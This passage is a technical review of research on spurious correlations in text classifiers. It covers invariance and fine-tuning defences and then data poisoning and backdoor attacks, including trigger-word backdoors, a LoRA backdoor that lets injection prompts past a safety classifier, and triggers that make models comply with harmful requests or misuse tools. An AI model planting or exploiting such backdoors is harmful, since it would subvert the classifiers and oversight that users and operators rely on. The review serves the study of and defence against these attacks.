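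The evidence on hidden common causes is weaker. In the same search, standard training beat IRM in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise, by 2.3 to 5.4 points when λ was 100, contrary to the paper's claim that IRM consistently came out ahead. Standard training scored between 78% and 88% on the news articles in this search, compared with 24.4% in the main experiment, so the search probably used a much weaker attack. IRM may therefore help when a correlation of this type is strong and slightly hurt performance when it is weak.

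IRM also requires the cue's strength to differ between the environments. If the cue is equally strong in both, the penalty can't distinguish it from the text, and IRM does no better than standard training. A small difference was often enough to help, and larger differences usually helped more. An attacker could exploit this requirement by planting the cue at the same strength in every source of training data.

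IRM also needs a rule that stays the same across environments. If the label causes the text, there may be no such rule when label frequencies differ between environments. Suppose a review with certain words is three times as likely to be positive as negative where the labels are balanced. Where 80% of reviews are positive, a review with the same words is 12 times as likely to be positive as negative. No single probability is right in both environments, so IRM may treat useful words as unstable. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the labels balanced, so their experiments don't test this case.

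Another experiment tested a correlation that nobody had injected, between gender and profession in short biographies. The person's gender was typical of the profession in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies are very similar. Accuracy on that pair rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

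A strong penalty can overcorrect. In the film reviews with actors' names, IRM with λ = 100 lost 14.8 points of accuracy on negative reviews when Morgan Freeman's name, the positive cue, was added. On positive reviews, it gained 5.1 points when Adam Sandler's name was added, although Sandler was the negative cue. The average loss is only 4.9 points, which makes the classifier look almost unaffected by the names even though both still change its accuracy.

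All these results come from a linear layer on frozen features. A fully fine-tuned network can fit nearly every training label with confidence, and the derivatives are then close to zero whether or not it uses the cue. Earlier results on text were also less favourable. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a study that found limited benefits from using MultiNLI's genres as environments, but better results from environments built around a known bias. Someone may therefore need to suspect the cue before they can choose environments that expose it.

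### Causal fine-tuning

Yu and colleagues assume neither a known cue nor several environments. Their method, causal fine-tuning, uses the pretrained model as a kind of second environment, since that model was not trained on the biased labels.

1. Make two copies of BERT. Freeze one and fine-tune the other on the labelled reviews. Each review now has two representations, a frozen view r₀ and a tuned view r₁.
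2. Train a small network to extract a stable component, C, from either view. Its loss is ‖p(c | r₀) − p(c | r₁)‖² − H(p(c | r₀)) − H(p(c | r₁)), where H is entropy. The first term makes the two views agree on C. The entropy terms reward variety, so that the network can't achieve agreement by giving every review the same C.
3. Extract local features, Φ, from the tuned model's embedding layer, which represents tokens before BERT has combined them with their context. Divide the review into ten stretches, average the tokens in each, average the results, and pass them through another small network.
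4. Shuffle the local features among the reviews in a batch. Train the classifier to predict each review's label from its own C and another review's Φ.
5. To classify a new review, shuffle the local features in the test batch 20 times and average the 20 predictions. The frozen copy is no longer necessary.

The last step approximates the probability of the label if someone had set the text from outside:

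p(y | do(x)) ≈ (1/20) Σₖ p(y | C, Φₖ)

where Φₖ is the local features the review receives in shuffle k. The prediction for one review thus depends slightly on which others are in its batch, and a review classified alone would have nothing to exchange features with.

The shuffling stops the classifier from using the suffix information in Φ, because another review's suffix doesn't predict this review's label. But C can also contain suffix information. Both copies of BERT read the same suffixed text, and a linear layer on the frozen copy alone followed the suffix on about 91% of Amazon reviews where the suffix and the sentiment conflicted. Making the views agree can therefore preserve the suffix information along with the sentiment.

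The published algorithm also differs from the theory behind it. In the theory, the classifier learns from matching pairs of C and Φ and averages over Φ afterwards. In the algorithm, Φ is already shuffled during training, so it carries no information about the label. An ideal classifier would therefore ignore Φ and make the same predictions as a variant that uses C alone. In the experiments, however, the full method scored 3.0 points above that variant on Amazon at a cue strength of 10%, and 7.0 points above on the platform-name test. The shuffled features may have helped by acting as random noise, which often makes networks less dependent on details of the training data.

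Other variants partly support this reading. Replacing the frozen view with a second copy of the tuned view lowered the platform-name score at 10% from 49.22 to 37.24, about the same as standard fine-tuning, so the frozen view is essential. The choice of layer for Φ mattered less, since the five layers tried gave scores between 44.21 and 49.36, well above the 37.97 for standard fine-tuning in the same set of runs.

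### How does it compare with weight averaging?

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages weights from different points in training, without relying on a causal theory or trying to find the spurious cue. This tends to produce a model that behaves much the same when its weights change slightly. Yu and colleagues also tested WISE, which averages the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the pretrained one.

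| Test | Cue strength | Standard fine-tuning | SWA | WISE | Causal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon suffixes | 90% | 92.39 | 92.19 | 92.45 | 92.37 |
| Amazon suffixes | 10% | 49.33 | 59.75 | 50.40 | 56.40 |
| Yelp suffixes | 90% | 92.89 | 92.82 | 93.16 | 93.03 |
| Yelp suffixes | 10% | 49.24 | 62.92 | 55.91 | 58.40 |
| Platform names | 90% | 91.39 | 91.26 | 91.34 | 90.59 |
| Platform names | 10% | 37.78 | 47.41 | 31.83 | 49.22 |

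At a strength of 10%, causal fine-tuning beat standard fine-tuning by 7 to 11 points on all three tests. But weight averaging beat causal fine-tuning on both suffix tests, by 3.4 points on Amazon and 4.5 on Yelp.

Causal fine-tuning moved ahead when the Amazon reviews had a higher dose of suffixes. At a strength of 10%, it led by 1.27 points at four times the dose and by 0.06 points at eight times. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that causal structure matters more as the attack gets stronger. Under that explanation, the lead should have grown when the dose doubled, but it almost disappeared.

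On the platform-name test, causal fine-tuning led by 1.8 points at a strength of 10%. Significance tests found no difference between causal fine-tuning and weight averaging at 70% (p = 0.969) or 50% (p = 0.624), and causal fine-tuning was significantly worse at 90%. Yu and colleagues did not report tests at 30% and 10% because they considered the margins very large. The margin over standard fine-tuning was very large, but the margin over weight averaging was not. On this evidence, the two methods are about equally good, and weight averaging is much simpler.

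Part of the benefit of causal fine-tuning and weight averaging may come from fitting the training data more closely. On Amazon, the training score was 96.56 for standard fine-tuning, 98.58 for causal fine-tuning and 99.60 for weight averaging, and their scores at a strength of 10% follow the same order. The order is the same on Yelp. The standard model was the version that scored best on validation data containing the cue. That version may have been saved before the model had learned much from the conflicting reviews, since Tu and colleagues found that models keep learning from exceptions after ordinary validation accuracy has levelled off. A comparison with standard fine-tuning at its final training step would help to settle this.

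### Staying close to the pretrained model

Another way to use the pretrained model is to limit how far fine-tuning can move from it. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* introduces four versions of this idea under the name NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"):

- NFL-F freezes the language model and trains only the final classification layer.
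- NFL-CO penalises changes in the model's representation of each token, measured by cosine distance.
- NFL-CP penalises changes in the model's weights with the term Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)², where θᵢ⁰ is a weight's pretrained value.
- NFL-PT freezes the model but adds 40 trainable vectors, which act like an extra prompt.

In the Amazon training data for this experiment, every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. In the Jigsaw data, every comment containing "people" was toxic. Biased accuracy is measured on a test set with the same correlations, and robust accuracy on texts that contain a cue word but were sampled without the correlation.

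| Method | Amazon, biased | Amazon, robust | Jigsaw, biased | Jigsaw, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| NFL-F | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| NFL-CO | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| NFL-CP | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| NFL-PT | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Final layer retrained on unbiased data | 93.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Trained only on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

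NFL-CP and NFL-PT came within a few points of a model trained on unbiased data. They also did better than retraining the final layer of a biased model, even though the retraining used a full set of unbiased examples. Retraining with only 5% of those examples gave a robust accuracy of 83.1% on Amazon. These results suggest that fine-tuning on biased data damages the representation of the cue words, and that retraining the final layer can't fully repair it.

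Freezing the model does not protect against every cue, though. Yu and colleagues tested a frozen BERT with a linear layer, which is almost the same method as NFL-F, and it relied on the suffix far more than standard fine-tuning did. The results probably differ because of the cues. Many reviews contain neither "book" nor "movie", so the classifier has to learn sentiment from those reviews. Every review in the suffix benchmark has a suffix, and a linear layer can apparently extract it from frozen features more easily than it can extract sentiment. LoRA at rank 1 also restricts changes to the model, but in Mateos Salles's experiments it was usually more vulnerable to heavy injection than higher ranks were.

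NFL assumes that the pretrained model is free of the correlation. This is reasonable for a suffix that an attacker has just invented, but less so for the name of an actor or social group. If pretraining has already linked such a name to praise or abuse, staying close to the pretrained model preserves the link.

### Removing one direction from the gradients

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to find the spurious pattern in the weight changes from fine-tuning. Their method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), trains the model twice.

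In the first run, it fine-tunes the model normally with LoRA. For each weight matrix that LoRA adjusts, it then finds the strongest single direction of change, which consists of an input pattern v and an output pattern u. (These are the leading singular vectors of the change.) The second run starts again from the pretrained model and removes that direction from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

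The model can still use anything that pretraining had stored along this direction, but fine-tuning adds almost nothing to it.

The method works only if the strongest direction is the spurious one. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that this is approximately true under three assumptions: the spurious pattern pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the pattern is unexpected enough under the pretrained model to produce large gradients, and the task is complex enough that its own weight changes spread over many directions. If the task's average gradient has size m and spreads evenly over r directions, and the spurious gradient has average size a, the main error in the estimated direction is at most 2m/(a√r).

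GRASP was tested on models that generate text. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code made 4.0% of its coherent answers to unrelated questions misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. With GRASP, none were misaligned, and performance on the coding task fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%. Training on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts raised the probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, the probability rose only to 0.397.

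These results may not carry over to a sentiment classifier with injected suffixes. Sorting reviews into positive and negative is a much narrower task than writing code or giving medical advice, so the strongest direction could be sentiment itself. Removing it would damage the classifier and leave the suffix's effect in place. Conflicting reviews also push the weights the opposite way from aligned ones, which breaks the assumption of a consistent pattern. An experimenter could check the result by planting a known suffix and seeing whether the direction GRASP removes responds to it.

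### What does robustness cost?

A classifier that stops using a useful cue usually loses some accuracy on data like its training data. IRM lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points in the nine controlled experiments. NFL-CP lost 0.4 points on Amazon and 1.7 on Jigsaw, while NFL-F lost 6.2 and 11.2. The classifiers that Veitch and colleagues trained with the matching penalty also did somewhat worse when the correlation was as strong as in training.

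A very small loss can mean the method hasn't removed the cue. Causal fine-tuning scored within 0.02 points of standard fine-tuning on Amazon at a strength of 90%, but still got about 48% of conflicting reviews wrong.

The defender can often control the loss in accuracy by adjusting a penalty. On the reviews with actors' names, standard training had an average accuracy of 73.9% over matching, absent and misleading names. Raising IRM's penalty weight λ from 10 to 100 lowered its average accuracy from 74.5% to 70.4%, but reduced the drop caused by a misleading name from 14.6 points to 4.9. The best setting also depends on how common the cue is. When 25% of the training reviews had an inserted name, IRM with λ at 50 had better average accuracy than standard training, and a misleading name lowered accuracy by 11.5 points instead of 29.1.

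Choosing the penalty weight requires information that a defender may not have. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ for their controlled experiments by comparing accuracy on test data in which the cue was reversed, and the NFL experiments compared biased and robust accuracy across a range of penalty weights. A company with only ordinary validation data will tend to choose the weakest penalty, because using the cue raises the validation score.

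### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose each review consists of one opinion word, "wonderful" or "terrible", and one suffix. The word and the suffix each match the label 90% of the time, and they are independent given the label. If someone replaced both with arbitrary codes, nobody could tell from the training data which codes stood for the opinion words.

The same training data could be followed by either of two shifts. In the first, the suffix reverses and the words keep their meaning. In the second, the words reverse, perhaps because reviewers have become sarcastic, and the suffix remains reliable. A classifier that relies on the words scores 90% after the first shift and 10% after the second, and one that relies on the suffix does the opposite. A method that uses only the training data must produce the same classifier in both cases. Yu and colleagues accordingly describe learning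 under distribution shift as ill-posed without assumptions.

Each method needs outside information to tell genuine features from spurious ones. Distribution-matching penalties rely on a person's statement that the suffix is irrelevant. IRM relies on the division into environments and the assumption that genuine features are stable across them. *ZIN* (2022) describes a method that works without a ready-made division but needs auxiliary information about each example, such as the date a review was posted. The method uses this information to sort the examples into environments across which the relation between features and labels varies as much as possible, then looks for a rule that holds in all of them.

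Such assumptions can be wrong about genuine features as well as cues. "Cheap" may be praise in a review of phone cases and a complaint in a review of jewellery. If these product categories were the training environments, IRM would discourage the classifier from using the word, even though it expresses the reviewer's opinion in both categories.

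## How does injection differ from data poisoning and backdoors?

Researchers made nearly all the edits described so far to study how classifiers fail. An attacker who wants a classifier to fail usually has less access to the data and needs the model to look normal.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical version of data poisoning, in which an adversary chooses a small share of the training examples, the rest come from the real distribution, and the victim tries to learn a good classifier from the mix. A backdoor is a more specific attack, in which the model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger, and then gives the label the attacker wants. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the data, though they can also edit a model's weights directly.

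| | Injection as a test | Data poisoning in general | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Measure how far a classifier relies on a cue | Change what the model learns, for example to make it less accurate | Get a chosen label whenever the trigger appears |
| Access | All the training and test data | Part of the training data | Usually part of the training data, sometimes the whole training process |
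| Share of training texts edited | Often all of them, or a large part of one class | Any share, usually small | 1% to 20% in most tests on classifiers |
| Labels | Stay true | May be false | Usually false, but true in "clean-label" attacks |
| Input at test time | The researcher changes how cue and label go together | The attacker need not touch it | The attacker adds the trigger |
| Accuracy on ordinary test data | High | Often lower | Almost unchanged |

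Yu and colleagues' suffix benchmark belongs in the first column. It would be an awkward attack because the attacker would have to edit nearly the whole dataset and then wait for a correlation shift that someone else controls.

SSTI is closer to a backdoor. Its dates occur in only one class, and a single date per training text was enough to control nearly all of a model's predictions. However, the labels stay correct, and the dates appear in a much larger share of the training texts than most attackers could manage.

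*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* describes experiments that added a visual pattern to a few correctly labeled images of one class, in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. One to three altered images were enough for some networks to link the pattern to the class. Accuracy barely changed on clean images but fell significantly when every test image had the pattern. The measure of learning is lenient because it counts any test image for which the pattern raises the class's probability by more than 10 percentage points, even if the prediction stays the same.

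### How much does the cue reveal?

The difference in prevalence can be put in bits, with the same entropy H that Mateos Salles and colleagues use to define a spurious token. The average information from a cue Z about the label Y is the uncertainty it removes:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

With two equally common labels, the label entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. If every text has a suffix that matches the label 90% of the time, knowing the suffix leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the suffix provides 0.53 bits of information about each text's label.

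A trigger that occurs in 1% of texts, always with the same label, removes all uncertainty about the label of those texts, which the suffix never does. The labels of the other 99% are split 49 to 50, so their uncertainty is still almost exactly 1 bit. The trigger therefore provides about 0.01 bits of information per text on average, roughly a fiftieth of what the suffix provides.

These averages explain why a backdoor hardly affects ordinary accuracy, and the labels help explain why a model learns it. Suppose a classifier that reads the text gives the true label a probability of 99%. If the attacker leaves the label true, the loss on that example is −log₂ 0.99, or 0.014 bits, so learning the trigger can barely reduce it. If the attacker changes the label, the loss is −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits, over 450 times as much. The gradient at the classifier's output is also 99 times as large, because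 it is proportional to the probability not assigned to the given label.

False labels make a trigger much easier to plant but also easier to notice, because anyone who reads the text can see that its label is wrong.

### Backdoors made of ordinary words

*BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) builds a backdoor without false labels or strange strings by strengthening the correlations between many ordinary words and one label. The method picks a word, uses a language model to find places where it would sound natural in texts that already have the target label, then repeats this with another word. In one example, the trigger words include "just", "really" and "actually". To set off the backdoor, the attacker works as many of these words as possible into a new text.

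Weak cues can add up to strong evidence, so no single word needs to be a strong cue. A word that appears with the target label 70% of the time gives odds of 7 to 3 for that label. Five such words together give odds of about 69 to 1 if they are independent given the label.

The table shows how often the attack made BERT predict the target label when 1% of the training texts were poisoned. It also includes two earlier clean-label attacks for comparison. One rewrites texts to fit a rare sentence structure, and the other rewrites them in the style of the Bible.

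| Dataset | Texts altered | BITE | BITE, attacker sees only own texts | Sentence structure | Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 69 | 62.8% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 17.0% |
| Hate speech | 77 | 79.1% | 63.3% | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| Emotions in tweets | 33 | 47.6% | 30.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |

Accuracy on clean text stayed within a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. But the best results require word counts for the whole training set. Without them, the attack's success rate on the film reviews falls by half, and its advantage over the sentence-structure attack mostly disappears.

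Some of the attack's successes may also be correct classifications. The method can alter a large part of a text, and human raters scored it 0.78 out of 1 for keeping the original label. If the added words make a negative review sound positive, a classifier that labels it positive is correct.

Yavuz and Gursoy (2024), in *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, used a meaningful phrase as the trigger. To bias the classifier against strong male actors, they inserted a sentence praising a male actor as strong, or a variant with a synonym, into some training reviews and changed those reviews' labels to negative. Such an attacker doesn't have to control later inputs, because ordinary reviewers will write about actors anyway.

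The paper's summary gives a success rate of 100% once the poisoning rate reaches 3%, but the results vary more than this suggests. The table gives the success rates when the planted adjective was "powerful".

| Model and dataset | 1% poisoned | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full film reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, full film reviews | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM (an older type of network), full film reviews | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
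| LSTM, single sentences | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, full film reviews | 0% | 6.1% | 42.4% | 100% |

Almost all the success rates in the paper are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that Yavuz and Gursoy measured them on only 33 texts. A perfect score on 33 texts is compatible with a true rate as low as 91%.

The choice of word mattered for the weaker models. At a 5% poisoning rate, the attack on logistic regression succeeded 33.3% of the time with "strong", which is common in film reviews, and 100% of the time with "vigorous", which is rare. Natural uses of a word dilute the planted correlation. If the training set has 25,000 reviews and natural uses are evenly split between the labels, about 71% of the reviews containing "strong" are negative, compared with about 99% for "vigorous". Against BERT, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with either word.

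The attack clearly works with the planted phrase, but the evidence that the models learned a general bias against male actors is weak. Yavuz and Gursoy replaced the planted adjective with "robust", which they had not used in the poisoned reviews. When the planted adjective was "powerful", BERT still labeled every full review negative at poisoning rates of 3% and above. The attack carried over much less from other adjectives. At a 5% poisoning rate, its success rate on BERT with "robust" was 21.2% after training on "strong" and zero after training on "capable" or "vigorous". Even the result for "powerful" is ambiguous, because the new sentence differs from the planted one only in the adjective, so the model may have learned the other words. A matching sentence about an actress would have separated the two explanations, but Yavuz and Gursoy report no such test. When software paraphrased the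 reviews, the attack's success rate on BERT fell to 18.2% or less for full reviews.

### Is a backdoor a spurious correlation?

He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, argue that it is. In both cases a simple feature goes along with a label, and the model does well until the feature misleads it. A statistic that finds spurious features should then find triggers too. Theirs is

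z = (p̂(y | a) − p(y)) / √(p(y)(1 − p(y))/n)

where n is the number of training texts that contain feature a, p̂(y | a) is the share of those texts with label y, and p(y) is the label's share of the whole dataset. With two balanced labels, this is the test that Gardner and colleagues derived for artefacts. A word that always has the same label then gets a score of √n, which is 26 if it occurs in 673 texts and 116 if it occurs in 13,470. Those are 1% and 20% of the film-review sentences He and colleagues used.

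The filter computes the score for words and pieces of sentence structure. It treats features at least 18 standard deviations from the average score as suspicious and discards training texts that contain them before any model is trained on the data.

He et al. tested the filter after poisoning 20% of the training texts and changing their labels. Each cell in the table gives the attack's success rate on BERT without the filter and then with it. The figure in brackets is how often a model trained on clean data predicts the target label by mistake.

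| Dataset | Inserted rare words | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 100 → 9.0 (9.0) | 100 → 3.4 (2.9) | 95.9 → 29.7 (16.9) |
| Offensive tweets | 99.9 → 32.8 (32.6) | 100 → 37.1 (38.5) | 99.9 → 59.3 (59.0) |
| News topics | 99.9 → 0.7 (0.6) | 99.7 → 0.7 (0.7) | 99.8 → 99.5 (4.1) |
| Question answering | 100 → 5.6 (5.4) | 100 → 5.2 (4.2) | 99.1 → 19.1 (3.9) |

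The filter does about as well as possible against inserted words and sentences. Nearly all of the 32.8% on offensive tweets comes from errors that a clean model also makes.

Poisoning that relies on sentence structure is harder to filter out. On the news articles, the filter caught about 93% of the poisoned texts, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. The 1,550 or so poisoned texts left, about 2.6% of the filtered data, were enough. A filter that catches most poisoned texts is therefore of little use here, because it has to catch almost all of them.

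The result also depends on the model and the poisoning rate. On the question-answering task, the sentence-structure attack still succeeded 60.3% of the time against the base version of RoBERTa after filtering, compared with 19.1% against BERT. With 1% of the film-review sentences poisoned, a words-only version of the filter reduced the success rate from 75.6% to 38.2%. That version missed 17% of the poisoned sentences, perhaps because z grows with the number of affected texts.

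In the worst case, the filter discarded 37.6% of the clean news articles, though accuracy on clean text hardly changed. It also relies on backdoor triggers being rare. In the suffix benchmark every review has a suffix, so discarding all reviews with a suspicious token would leave no data, and discarding only those whose suffix matches their label would leave 1,000 reviews in which the suffix always points to the wrong label.

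BITE is difficult to filter because its trigger words are common and none of them needs an extreme score. Gupta and colleagues suggest deleting suspicious words instead of whole texts, with a much lower threshold of z = 3. At a 5% poisoning rate on film-review sentences, this reduced BITE's success rate only from 66.2% to 56.7%. It reduced the sentence-structure attack's success rate more, from 49.9% to 33.9%.

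Treating backdoors as spurious correlations has worked fairly well for finding triggers, but it explains the model's error less convincingly. A classifier that relies too heavily on a 90% suffix goes beyond what its training data support, whereas one that follows a trigger paired with false labels has learned exactly the pattern in its training data, which a better learner would also have learned.

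### Shortcut removal as a defence

If triggers are shortcuts, methods for removing shortcuts might remove them as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, adapt a technique called product of experts, which Clark and colleagues had earlier used against known dataset biases. They train two models together. One is deliberately weak and consists of only the first few layers of BERT, so it should pick up easy patterns such as triggers. The other is the main model. If b and p are the probabilities the two models assign, the combined prediction is

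p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

where β sets the weak model's influence. Training lowers the error of the combined prediction, but only the main model is used after that.

Suppose the weak model has learned the trigger and gives the target label 99%, while the main model gives it 50%. With β = 1, the combined prediction is 99%. The gradient on the main model's logit for the target label then has size 0.01 instead of 0.5, so training on this example does little to make the main model learn the trigger.

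False labels create a problem that ordinary dataset bias doesn't. If a glowing review contains a trigger and is labeled negative, the main model can ignore the trigger and still learn from the example that praise is negative. Liu and colleagues therefore add one of several standard techniques for learning from noisy labels. On news articles poisoned with rare words, the product of experts alone was 89.8% accurate on clean text. Adding R-Drop, which trains a model to make consistent predictions when random parts of it are switched off, raised this to 94.9%, about the same as an undefended model.

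The defence works much better than the filter from He et al. against triggers based on sentence structure. On news articles with 20% poisoning, the version with R-Drop reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 11.3%. With three types of trigger mixed in one training set, the success rate fell from 97–100% to 6–13% on three tasks. The results were similar for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

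On Llama 2, two of the attacks on offensive tweets had a success rate of zero. A clean BERT mistakenly gives the target label in 5% or 6% of such cases, so zero may be too low for a model that ignores the trigger. The main model may have learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label, which would be a smaller shortcut in the other direction.

A defender also has to choose β without any clean data. Liu and colleagues do this by collecting training examples on which the weak model has high confidence and the main model has low confidence. These examples are probably poisoned, so a good β should make the main model predict labels that differ from the given ones.

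All of this depends on the trigger being easier to learn than the task. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) makes a similar assumption for images. Its defence reduced the success rates of three attacks from 91–100% to zero, but the paper notes that an attacker who knows about the defence could design poisoned images that the shortcut part of the network doesn't learn early. BITE's trigger words might be an example of this problem in text, since a weak model could confuse them with ordinary opinion words, but Liu and colleagues didn't test such a trigger.

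The survey *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that few studies have treated backdoors as spurious correlations, and suggests invariant feature learning as another possible defence. This seems less promising for a trigger with a fixed label, because methods such as IRM look for correlations that vary between environments, and the trigger's correlation with its label doesn't vary.

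### When is a feature a trigger?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

Pasting pictures of hats onto some of the cat images in a large image dataset, without changing the labels, made a classifier more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. The edited training images are plausible, since a cat can wear a hat. In another case, no edits were needed because the dataset's own pictures of tennis balls had already taught classifiers to answer "tennis ball" when someone adds a ball to an unrelated image.

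Similar cases occur in text. Wang and Culotta's classifier treated the name Steven Seagal as strong evidence of a negative review, although nobody had planted that association. Anyone who wanted to lower a review's score could have used the name as a trigger.

Every defence must therefore assume something, and an attacker can try to violate that assumption. Some defences assume that the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones, and others that the trigger is small. Others assume that training on poisoned examples never helps the model classify clean ones, which fails when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. Some methods guarantee safety against a limited number of poisoned examples by ignoring any feature that occurs fewer times than that limit, but real datasets contain many rare features that a classifier needs.

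Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with some feature when k other training examples have it too. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. A trigger should have a high strength, because a few examples teach the model to follow it. To estimate these quantities for a small red square in 1% of an image dataset, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

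This assumption is appealing because an attacker can't easily evade it. Any natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger. But a strong feature may also be useful. The assumption's proponents acknowledge that a few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve accuracy on that breed, and that a defence that removed them would do harm. An unusual technical term might be similarly useful to a text classifier.

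### Who could edit the training text?

An attacker's access to training data depends on where the text comes from. Gupta and colleagues point to dataset hubs and to user-generated text such as Wikipedia and Twitter. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. An attacker might also infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, but Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied this route much less.

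Review classifiers may be unusually exposed to poisoning. When the label is the reviewer's own star rating, anyone who posts a review supplies both the text and the label. A poisoner could then plant a phrase with a false label without breaking into any system.

A model's publisher is in an even stronger position. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies the case where someone trains a LoRA adapter, a small file of added weights, and uploads it to a public hub. Users of the adapter never see the training data. Lelle's example is a classifier that flags prompts meant to override a language model's instructions. A backdoor would let an attacker who knows the trigger get such prompts past the classifier.

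### How many examples does it take?

Lelle started with 546 clean training examples and added malicious prompts containing a trigger and labeled "benign". The model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. The figures for 15 to 23 examples are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Poisoned examples added | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 22 | 23 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
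| Attack success | 2% | 31% | 56% | 73% | 69% | 92% | 100% |

Accuracy on clean prompts stayed near 95% throughout. The attack needed fewer examples on the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, with a success rate of 58% after five and close to the maximum after 15. Success also depended on the adapter's rank, averaging 52.8% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32 with 25 poisoned examples. This agrees with Mateos Salles's finding that a higher rank can strengthen a lightly planted cue.

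These results come from one small dataset with 60 malicious test prompts. Lelle's attacker is a publisher who controls all the training data and can add as many examples as necessary, so the low number required matters less than it would to an outsider who can contribute only a few texts.

In much larger experiments, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. At every size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

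Laplace's rule of succession suggests why the number of poisoned texts matters more than their share of the dataset. Only texts that contain the trigger are evidence about which label goes with it. If n texts contain the trigger and all have the same label, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next such text has that label too. This is 96% for 25 texts and 99.6% for 250, however large the rest of the dataset is. The calculation assumes that the trigger doesn't occur naturally. A common word has more natural uses in a larger dataset, so the attacker needs more poisoned texts to outweigh them.

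Backdoors that produce complicated behaviour need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to make a 4-billion-parameter model misuse its software tools in response to a trigger. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked reliably, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. A classifier's backdoor only has to change one label, so the lower counts are probably the better guide for classifiers.

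A backdoor may also fade before anyone uses it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, but they didn't test whether any would survive the full training that a commercial model receives. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked its backdoors through later training. When 0.01% or less of the pretraining data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after that training. A backdoor in a text classifier is less likely to fade if the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, since fine-tuning is often the last training step.

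Adding clean data does not reliably counter poisoning, and it can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor by itself but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task. If every example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model has no evidence that the two are connected. Clean examples provide that evidence by showing normal behaviour without the trigger. Someone who checks the poisoned texts one at a time could therefore underestimate what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

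## Can an injected cue be found and removed?

The difficulty of removing an injected cue depends mostly on whether the defender knows what it is. A defender who knows that the cue is a suffix or a date can delete it from the training text with a short program. A defender who has only a dataset of unknown quality must either find the cue first or clean the text without knowing what to look for.

### Counting words and labels

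The simplest audit counts how often each word occurs with each label, which requires only the training data and no prior idea of the cue. *No More Distractions* (2024) applies this to SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, by finding each word's most common label and how often the word occurs with it. With three balanced labels, an uninformative word would occur with its most common label about a third of the time. "Nobody" occurs with "contradiction" 99% of the time.

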